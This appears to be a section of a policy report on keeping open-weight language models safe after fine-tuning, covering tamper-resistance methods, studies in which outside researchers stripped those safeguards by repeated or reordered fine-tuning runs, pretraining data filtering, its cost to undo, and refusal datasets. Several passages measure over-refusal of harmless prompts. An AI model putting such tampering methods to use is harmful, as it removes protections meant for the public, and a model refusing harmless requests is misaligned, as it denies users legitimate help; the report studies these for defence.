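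In other tests, harmless fine-tuning weakened the defences. The hardening method RepNoise largely failed in a 2024 study after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, although the researchers used examples known to weaken safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* reports that defences based on circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, also weakened. Protection against accidental weakening therefore has to be shown for each defence, with the kinds of data that customers use.

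### Why developers' own results look better

The 2024 study of RepNoise also covered TAR, and it explains much of the gap between developers' claims and outsiders' results. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 experiments on fine-tuning and refusals, co-led it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the models published by the two methods' designers, using only the kinds of attack that the designers said their methods could withstand.

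In their simplest experiment, Qi and colleagues changed only the order of the attacker's training examples. RepNoise's designers had always used the same order, so each of their attacks had only one possible outcome. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the examples shuffled. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the same model without the defence.

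TAR showed the same pattern. Its designers had reported that two attacks recovered no dangerous biology knowledge and that a third raised the WMDP-Bio score only to about 45%. In the repeated runs, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The designers' figures weren't false, since they fell within the range of outcomes, but each described a single outcome, and an attacker could run an attack several times and keep the best result.

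Averages also hid failures. TAR's designers tested it against 28 attacks and reported the mean, but 20 of the attacks were variations on one approach with the same data. One kind of attack, which accounted for only two of the 28, largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, for example, the mean would be 28%. The safeguard would look almost completely successful, even though a criminal would use one of the two attacks that worked.

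Even the format of the questions changed the results. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, no better than random guessing. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and graded the full replies, the model scored above 45% without any tampering, so the knowledge had not been removed. TAR's designers, Tamirisa and colleagues, released a second version without this fault, and in their conclusion they claim robustness only under the tests they considered.

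Later reviewers found the same pattern in defences other than the two from 2024. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In independent tests, the best defences lasted only around several hundred steps. Ordinary refusal training and unlearning usually fail within dozens of steps.

Part of that gap comes from the units, since one training step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps are 4,800 examples. But the difference in units can't explain why TAR's designers had to cut their own claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

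Designers tend to test the attacks their defence was built to stop, while outside testers start by looking for attacks it doesn't cover. There is also no agreed standard test, which Casper and colleagues warn could encourage developers to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built against fine-tuning can also fail under methods that involve no training.

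### The cost in knowledge and skill

Hardening can make a model less useful by reducing its knowledge or reasoning ability, making it refuse harmless requests, or slowing its training on legitimate tasks. Outside researchers have measured the loss of knowledge and reasoning fairly well, the refusals unevenly, and the slower training hardly at all.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SEAM is the method that causes harmful training to damage the whole model. The table shows their results alongside those from the published TAR models, which were built to suppress dangerous biology knowledge.

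| Test | Ordinary Llama | With TAR | With SEAM | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.0% | 47.4% | 63.0% | Kuo and colleagues |
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.0% | Not tested | Qi and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | About 45% | 18% | Not tested | Hossain and colleagues |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% | Not tested | Qi and colleagues |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% | Not tested | Qi and colleagues |

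TAR's designers reported a drop of about 12 points on MMLU, and Qi and colleagues found a similar one. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On school mathematics, where the model has to write out its reasoning, the hardened version often produced nonsense, so a developer who measured only general knowledge would have missed the worst of the damage.

Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM caused a loss of five points, while its designers had reported a loss of less than one on a different model and other tests. CRL left general knowledge intact but gave almost no protection against malicious tampering. CTRL and T-Vaccine show that a large loss does not guarantee protection.

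A second benchmark from 2026 builds the cost into its score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tuned 11 models on harmful material for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point they calculated

resistance = safety × capability

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.316 over the whole run, and a Llama model hardened with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while teaching it to behave safely, averaged 0.321. Each test had only 100 questions, so that difference means little. TAR came last of the 11, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text.

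TAR's separate averages were 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. Guessing on WMDP-Bio would give a safety score of 0.75, and guessing on the general tests would probably have earned more than 0.144. The TAR model apparently gave fewer correct answers than guessing would on both, which suggests that it often gave no answer the software could mark. Such failures would raise its safety score and lower its capability score. The formula is also questionable because it credits an undefended model for general ability that an attacker would welcome. It suits someone who values safety and usefulness equally, but a developer worried about biological weapons might not value them equally.

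TAR also had the side effect of making the biology model less likely to refuse other harmful requests, which matters to the tutoring company. Even before anyone tampered with the model, TAR raised its rate of harmful answers from 4.3% to 18.8% on the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model forget some of its original refusals.

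### Over-refusal and slower customisation

Kuo and colleagues found that ordinary Llama refused 0.1% of harmless everyday instructions, compared with 2.6% for the SEAM version and 2.4% for the TAR version. A model with a billion weights refused 5.4% of them with TAR. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases of apology, which wouldn't detect gibberish answers.

When Qi and colleagues gave the second TAR model 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", it often replied with gibberish. To a biology teacher, this would be as bad as a refusal. The replies had a perplexity of 16.4, compared with 3.8 for ordinary Llama. Perplexity is higher when text reads less like normal language.

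Designers' own figures on over-refusal can mislead. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that its hardened models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions, but this is an easy test because exam questions seldom look dangerous. XSTest is harder because its prompts are harmless but sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

According to *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), however, the designers of circuit breakers trained their published models on data that included XSTest. When the researchers retrained the models without it, the Llama version answered slightly fewer of the harmless prompts, and the Mistral version answered far fewer because it had learned to produce gibberish as a defence. Hossain and colleagues included XSTest in their software but published no over-refusal rates for the defences they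 compared.

None of these outside studies measured how hardening affects fine-tuning for legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues measured how harmful a model became after fine-tuning on harmless text, but not how well it learned anything useful. The available figures come from the designers of the hardening methods, such as TAR's five-point gain on economics questions and SEAM's mixed results on four tasks. A proper test would fine-tune a hardened model and an ordinary one on the same legitimate task, let the tester choose the best settings for each, and compare their final accuracy and the training they needed.

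A related experiment shows why some loss of general performance may be hard to avoid. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a chosen subject during the later part of pretraining, with medicine as the test case. The stronger the suppression, the more medical text a model needed to catch up with an ordinary one. Mild suppression reduced general performance only slightly, but past a certain point, further suppression did much more general damage and added little resistance. Larger models had a better trade-off between resistance and general performance.

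The slower learning would be the purpose of the method if the suppressed subject were weapons, but it is extra work for a hospital that wants a medical model. Such conflicts are less frequent the more narrowly a developer can limit suppression to the dangerous subject, and the replies about microbiology suggest that TAR did this badly.

### The risk of false confidence

Some critics think weak hardening may be worse than none. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed tests can create a "false sense of security" that affects policy and release decisions. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions in its conference abstract against relying too heavily on these methods in their current state. A developer might publish a more dangerous model because it trusts the hardening, or a regulator might accept the hardening as proof that the model is safe.

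The reply is that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable, just as people buy safes although every safe can be opened. Qi and colleagues make this comparison themselves. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the buyer can decide whether that is enough. They accept that current defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against careless fine-tuning would be real progress. They object mainly to claims that go further than the tests support.

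Which side is right depends on what people do with the hardening. Suppose it lowers the expected harm from a model by a fraction r. If the developer then feels safe enough to release a model that is riskier by a fraction x, the public is worse off whenever

x > r / (1 − r)

If hardening prevents 10% of the harm a model would cause, releasing a model about 11% more dangerous cancels the benefit. Given results like those of TamperBench, hardening probably prevents only a small share of the harm from determined attackers, so even slight overconfidence in it could wipe out the benefit. A developer can avoid this risk by deciding whether to release the model as though it weren't hardened, as OpenAI did when it removed gpt-oss's refusals before testing it. Any protection from hardening is then a gain, to be weighed against its drawbacks for users.

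The size of the gain is uncertain. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier, since even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That estimate reflects small models, and each step costs more on a larger one. According to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nobody had yet rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with a model's size. Hardening could become a serious expense for attackers if that number grows with size, but if it shrinks, larger models might be no harder to tamper with than small ones. Tests on models with 8 billion weights can't establish which will happen with a trillion.

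## Leaving dangerous material out of training

Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text, so the model never learns it. Hardening methods instead start with a model that has already learned the material and try to stop people from recovering it.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, which is why a few examples can be enough to bring it back out. If the model never learned that knowledge, removing the refusals achieves little. *Deep Ignorance* gives the example of a model that never refuses but doesn't know how to make a bomb, and so is unlikely to help a bomb-maker. The attacker would have to find good texts on bomb-making and train the model on them.

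Only the developer can filter the pretraining data, because pretraining costs too much for anyone else to repeat. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining an open-weight model with 501 billion weights on 23.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Even the developer can't easily correct a filtering mistake. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start over.

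### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, published in 2025 by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text and the others on a version without documents related to the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, which neighbours knowledge of biological weapons.

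The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. A classifier then screens the rest to determine which to keep. It is a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training, and the whole process took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

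The researchers filtered most of the training data with the keyword list alone. For the first 500 billion tokens, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. They compared a strong and a weak filter only in the last 50 billion tokens. The strong filter again dropped every flagged document, 9.4% of the total, while the weak one kept those the classifier labeled harmless and dropped 5.0%. The classifier therefore labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless, so a developer who leaves it out loses a lot of ordinary science.

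The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the subject that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge.

The filter caused no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and exam subjects other than biology. But the models were weak even for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions, and none of the models had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Small losses might show up only in a more capable model or on harder tasks.

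The figure of 10,000 steps also depends on how the attacker trains. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model lasted only 126 steps at the highest learning rate, though the older defences failed sooner. The evidence that filtering outlasts those defences is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of steps.

### Finer filters and larger models

Nobody appears to have published a similar controlled experiment on a language model larger than 6.9 billion weights. Later studies used smaller models but compared several sizes, which gives some idea of how results change with size.

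In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small can't do anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases as well as whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a hazardous passage. Radford had already seen a model learn from such fragments when GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English web pages.

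Their largest model trained with this finer filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing power. With a filter that removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filters had more effect on larger models. On medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, and no worse on subjects further from medicine.

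*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the trend to models with 5 billion weights and to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Larger filtered models fell further behind on the subjects left out of their training, and a fixed amount of fine-tuning restored less of the missing knowledge.

However, the filter has to catch most of the material. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the filtered models learned the forbidden subjects about as well as an ordinary model does with 85% of its training. They propose a method, GRAM, that works better when labels are missing. It concentrates knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete before release. With GRAM, the models learned the forbidden subjects only as well as an ordinary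 model does with 60% of its training. One training run could then produce a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for publication. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a commercial model.

### Why OpenAI's filter made little difference

Mild filtering seems to have had little effect on what OpenAI's gpt-oss knew about biology. OpenAI reused the filters for weapons-related text that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Its researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They first removed the refusals from both models so that a refusal wouldn't look like ignorance. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on the biology tests, but its scores were about what you would expect from its general ability.

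Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. It is weak evidence against filtering in general, because half of the biology data remained and important facts tend to appear in many documents. The two models probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter. OpenAI suggested that an attacker might at least not gain much by putting the missing biology back, but that would only be because the model had already learned most of it.

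### Who filters in 2026

When *Deep Ignorance* came out, some developers said they filtered training data for safety, but none had explained their methods, how much text they removed or what difference it made. Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam gives only a little more detail. The company removed duplicates, pornography and sensitive personal data, and says it will add filters for individual harms in future models. For now, Beam depends on refusal training to turn away requests for help with weapons.

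Developers of specialised biology models have gone further. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The open version of ESM3, which models proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Sequences labelled by species are easier to filter than web text, where dangerous passages can turn up anywhere.

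### What filtering can't remove

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions written from biology abstracts, asked with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but adding circuit breaking after pretraining prevented this. None of the defences tested in the paper held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

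This is a serious weakness now that models routinely search the web, but the researchers point out that anyone who can find the right document can also read it without a model. A model helps most when the document is hard to understand or the answer is scattered across many sources. A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from the remaining training data. Thinking Machines considers this less likely in biology than in other fields, because much of biology consists of experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily deduce. The company accepts that a model with strong general reasoning might still work them out.

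Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Researchers found that models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. *Deep Ignorance* offers a plausible explanation. Technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a bad request, and it may need to have seen such behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Results are mixed even among technical subjects, and Casper and colleagues report that filtering was less durable for some narrow scientific topics than for whole fields.

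In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that has never read about software flaws can't exploit them or help a hospital find them. Roland and colleagues made models worse at predicting cybersecurity papers, but that is much less than removing the ability to attack a network while keeping the ability to defend one. They concede that a clean separation may be impossible when two abilities overlap heavily. A model can also gain cybersecurity skills in later training, as GLM-5.3 did.

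Filtering has drawbacks even when it works. *Deep Ignorance* warns that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when computing power is plentiful and data is scarce, models do best when trained on unfiltered text, including poor text. The experiments tested filters for quality, not safety, but they suggest that discarding harmless documents could hurt performance more as developers run short of text.

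Filtering also raises a political objection. *Position* (2026), a paper about the use of alignment methods for censorship, points out that a filter can remove material about a historical event or a political viewpoint as easily as material about a pathogen. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence every model trained on it without the developers' knowledge. Developers could respond by publishing what they remove, but for weapons research that would show people which documents to look for. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers kept their removed documents private for a similar reason. Developers could still publish an outline of their filtering rules and the share of documents removed from each field.

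### What it costs to undo a filter

The value of a training-data filter against a deliberate attacker is roughly what it costs to undo. For a model with 7 billion weights, that cost is about $200, according to an estimate published in 2026 and based on *Deep Ignorance*. The estimate is part of an argument about how expensive tampering would have to be today to stay above $10,000 for three years, while society prepares other defences.

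The answer depends on how fast costs fall. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year. It also estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these make a 4.2-fold annual fall in cost, so tampering would have to cost

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000

today. If only hardware improves, the figure is

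$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

Filtering at $200 falls short by a factor of about 3,700 in the first case and 137 in the second.

The starting figure of $200 is probably too high. Maiwald and colleagues estimate about $50 for a single fine-tuning run. The difference may arise because *Deep Ignorance* reports that its attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which could mean each attack or all four together. A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens require about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed and price Maiwald and colleagues assume, this would take about ten hours on one H100 chip and cost a little over $40.

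However, a 4.2-fold annual fall is probably too fast for this purpose. Most of it comes from better ways of building new models, while someone tampering with a model from 2026 has to work with its existing design. The attacker would still benefit from cheaper chips and better fine-tuning methods, so the true rate is likely to be closer to 1.4-fold a year. The faster rate still matters because it lowers the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, and nobody will pay more than that to undo a filter.

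Neither the $50 nor the $200 estimate includes the cost of finding suitable texts. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. How hard the data is to get depends on the subject. Most of the relevant protein sequences, for example, are already public.

An attacker may also need less expertise in future if AI systems can do the engineering. The $10,000 threshold is a guess. It would stop many hobbyists, but someone who can pay for a laboratory could probably afford it.

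### Does the cost rise with size?

The biggest uncertainty is how the cost changes with the size of the model. The 2026 argument uses the formula

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

where C is the cost of tampering with a model of N weights, C₀ is the known cost at size N₀, and k describes how steeply the cost rises. If an attacker needs the same number of tokens at every size, k is 1, because each token takes proportionally more computing in a larger model. A model with 700 billion weights would then cost 100 times as much to tamper with as one with 7 billion, or $5,000 to $20,000. To reach $27,000 from a starting point of $200, k would have to be about 1.1. To reach $740,000, it would have to be about 1.8.

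The rough estimates of k below are based on the amounts of fine-tuning reported in two studies from the autumn of 2026. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, left out viral proteins, and measured how much fine-tuning restored the lost ability. *DETER* compared filtering medical documents out of language models' training text with filtering plus suppression during pretraining.

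| Method | Increase in model size | Increase in computing needed to undo it | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone (*DETER*) | 9-fold, to 1 billion weights | 7-fold | 0.9 |
| Filtering plus suppression (*DETER*) | 9-fold, to 1 billion weights | 49-fold | 1.8 |
| Filtering of protein data (Maiwald and colleagues) | 4-fold, to 650 million weights | 9- to 16-fold | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Filtering of protein data (Maiwald and colleagues) | 5-fold, to 3 billion weights | 3- to 6-fold | 0.7 to 1.2 |

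With filtering alone, the cost of tampering seems to rise roughly in proportion to model size, at least among the larger models. At that rate, tampering with the biggest open models would cost much more than tampering with *Deep Ignorance*'s, but still less than $740,000. Suppression looks more promising, but its estimate comes from models with at most a billion weights, and the researchers used a gentler setting for the largest one, so extending the trend to a model 700 times as large would be little more than a guess.

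The actual amounts in both studies were small. Restoring the largest protein model cost less than $80. In *DETER*, filtering alone was undone after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, compared with 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. In *DETER*, the filter counted as undone once the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, which may depend partly on picking up their style, while *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions. The roughly 3,000-fold difference shows how much the amount of training needed to undo a filter depends on what counts as undoing it.

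Size may also protect the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes enough money and skill to limit this kind of misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. But they also note that a single modified copy can reach many users.

### What an ordinary customer gains

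If fine-tuning weakens the refusals of the tutoring company's chatbot, the likely result is a bad answer about self-harm, bullying or drugs. Filtering the training data does little to prevent this, because a model can give such answers without specialist knowledge, and no developer could remove everything related to those topics without ruining the model for other uses. Filtering does guarantee that training on school lessons won't accidentally bring back detailed knowledge of biological weapons, but the company was unlikely to have that problem.

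A model trained without material on a subject may still answer questions about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered medical questions with nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Useless answers about weapons do no harm, but a broad filter could cause a model to give a pupil confident wrong answers about ordinary biology. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model, about 78% of the lost ability concerned retroviruses, a family that includes HIV and that many researchers study for good reasons. Most of the effect was on viruses that infect people but aren't on the list of especially dangerous ones.

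Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model what to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The models trained with the finer filter declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. *Deep Ignorance* used that kind of filter, so a developer who copies it should check for over-refusal before release. Rathi and Radford tested only small models on a single subject, and the problem may fade in larger models.

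A filtered model still needs refusal training for harmful requests about subjects that weren't filtered out, and fine-tuning can weaken that training as easily as in any other model.

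## Refusal data for mixing into later fine-tuning

The most direct way to preserve a model's refusals through fine-tuning is to include some refusals in the fine-tuning data. A developer could publish a safety-mixing dataset alongside the weights. Each example would pair a request with the reply the developer wants, which is usually a refusal but may be a helpful answer to a harmless request that looks harmful. Downstream users would mix these examples with their own and train as usual.

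### How mixing works

Fine-tuning on lessons alone doesn't penalise the tutoring company's model for losing its refusals. Once the data includes refusals, the loss rises whenever a refusal becomes less probable, and the next training steps push the weights back. If a fraction r of the examples are safety examples, the average loss is

L = (1 − r) × L_task + r × L_safety

where L_task is the average loss on the user's own examples and L_safety the average loss on the safety examples. A larger r gives more weight to the refusals and less to the user's task.

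Suppose the company has 10,000 lessons and wants safety examples to make up 5% of the total. The number it needs, n, satisfies

n / (10,000 + n) = 0.05

so n is about 526. If each training step processes 16 examples, slightly fewer than one of them will be a safety example on average. Training takes about 5% longer if the safety examples are as long as the lessons.

### The first experiments

The idea became popular after Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tried it on models that had been pretrained but not trained to refuse. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's published collection of attempts to provoke bad replies, had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, and reviewed those replies by hand. They then fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 of these safety examples. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the mix, made the models substantially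 safer with little effect on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

Those models had no refusals to lose, so the experiment showed that a little data can create refusals, not that it can preserve them. Qi and colleagues tested preservation the same year by mixing Bianchi's data into their fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model's harmfulness rate was 91.8%. Adding 10 safety examples lowered it to 72.1%, adding 50 to 26.4%, and adding 100 to 23.0%. After training on the harmless Alpaca instructions, the rate was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000.

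In both series, the early additions produced most of the improvement, but the rate never came close to its starting level (1.8% and 5.5%). Qi and colleagues expected this, because OpenAI had trained the original model with human feedback, and imitating sample refusals may not achieve the same standard.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues later tested Bianchi's data on a Llama-2-7B model they had trained to refuse (*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, 2025). The benefit varied a lot with the task. After fine-tuning on chat summarisation, the model gave harmful replies to 29.7% of harmful prompts, but to only 2.7% when safety examples made up 3% of the data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the same share lowered the figure only from 32.3% to 21.7%. When the model was fine-tuned on 100 deliberately harmful examples, a 10% share of safety examples lowered it from 64.0% to 44.3%, which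 would do little to hinder an attacker.

To get people to use such data, Qi and colleagues suggested that open-source training software could mix it in by default. They also suggested that a model's licence could require users to mix in a safety dataset, or require fine-tuned versions to pass the model creator's checks before release. They admitted that such terms would be difficult to enforce against adversaries.

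### Good data and bad data

Public safety datasets already exist, but the wrong one can do more harm than none. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from BeaverTails, a set of 334,000 question-and-answer pairs with human safety labels, or from Aegis, Nvidia's content-safety dataset. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply, averaged over the seven tasks.

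| Safety data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's rate, while the same number from Aegis cut it by almost two thirds. Zhang and colleagues blame noise in the data. One of the examples they ranked lowest paired a question about slipping an insect into someone's food with a supposedly safe reply that went along with the idea.

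DataRx scores each example by comparing the dataset's reply with the reply the model would give anyway:

score = R(dataset's reply) − R(model's own reply)

R is higher when the model's internal activity on a reply looks more like its activity on known refusals than on known harmful answers. A high score therefore identifies requests that the dataset refuses but the model doesn't. In a simpler test, where the team replaced every reply with the same one-sentence refusal, requests that the model had been answering unsafely still gave better protection than requests it already refused.

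A cruder method, which kept only genuine refusals of harmful requests and sampled them evenly across kinds of harm, achieved much of the same gain. With Aegis, it came within three points of DataRx on all three models. With BeaverTails, it cut Llama's rate from 59.2% to 27.9%, though that was still worse than adding no safety data. A developer could do this filtering and sampling once, before publication, so that users don't have to.

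Even good data protects a model less after some kinds of fine-tuning than others. Random Aegis examples cut Llama's rate from 31.0% to 5.4% after training on school mathematics, but only from 28.5% to 21.8% after training on programming. A developer who has tested a dataset only on chatbots shouldn't promise much to a company building a coding assistant.

Adding more safety examples doesn't reliably help either. On the mathematics task, Zhang and colleagues found that a small number of Aegis examples made the model much safer, but further examples sometimes made it less safe again. With BeaverTails, each increase made the model less safe. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) reports a similar reversal with different data. After mathematics training, Llama 3 answered 0.9% of the prompts in one test unsafely when safety examples made up 10% of the mix, and 8.1% when they made up 30%. Both teams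 offer guesses about the cause, such as overfitting to a narrow range of risks. Until the cause is known, a published dataset needs a recommended share of the training mix and a list of the models and tasks on which the developer tested it.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal generally rose in the DataRx tests as the models became safer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* when they repeated Bianchi's recipe on newer models, using 21,000 training examples, 1,000 of which were refusals. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

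Lu and colleagues explain this by looking at how training on one prompt affects another. If the model learns to refuse prompt x, the probability that it refuses a different prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity between them:

ΔP(refuse x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is high for two prompts when training on one also changes the model's answer to the other. For example, it is high for a question about eliminating jobs at a company and a question about getting rid of people one dislikes. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes K, so each refusal the model learns also makes it more likely to refuse harmless prompts that have a high K with the harmful one. Lu and colleagues propose an extra training stage, before the refusal training, that separates harmful and harmless prompts in the model's internal representations. Most customers would not want to run this extra stage, but a dataset's author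 can reduce the unwanted refusals in other ways.

One option is to change the wording of the refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 examples from Bianchi's data and separated the stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") from the explanation that followed it. Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts answered 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. Trained on the explanations alone, it answered 71%, while its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the explanations named the particular request, it answered 80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 4% and 5% of the harmful ones on the two tests. For example, a request for ways to counterfeit money would get the reply that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties.

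In DataRx, choosing the longest replies in Aegis raised Llama's unsafe rate to 53.7%. This may not contradict Kim and Kim's finding. A long reply in a noisy dataset may be long because it partly answers the question, whereas Kim and Kim edited the same refusals in different ways. They also started from models with no refusal training, so someone still needs to check whether explanations preserve existing refusals as well as they create new ones.

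Another remedy is to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding one harmless jailbreak-style prompt for every harmful one cut an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of plain harmless prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%, but raised the rate of successful jailbreaks on one test from 2–3% to 5–8%. A school might accept more jailbreaks in exchange for fewer needless refusals, but a bank might not.

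Such a dataset can be small. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Less is Safer, a set of 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless lookalikes. On an overall score that counts both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests, it beat a public set of 262,000 examples on both models tested. Two larger sets without lookalikes produced safer Llama models that refused more harmless prompts. Those models answered 7% to 8% of the prompts in one jailbreak test unsafely and refused 59% and 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% and 35% for the Llama model trained on Less is Safer. Only two of the eight earlier datasets in the paper's comparison contain both harmful requests and lookalikes, so a developer who published a balanced set would fill a gap.

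### Languages and subjects that the data misses

Most of this research is in English. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a small model that Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing trained from scratch in Portuguese. After training on 291,223 ordinary examples, the model refused about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. The team then gave it a round of safety training that included 1,539 refusals in Portuguese, after which it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests. Four other Portuguese models refused between 3.2% and 70.6%.

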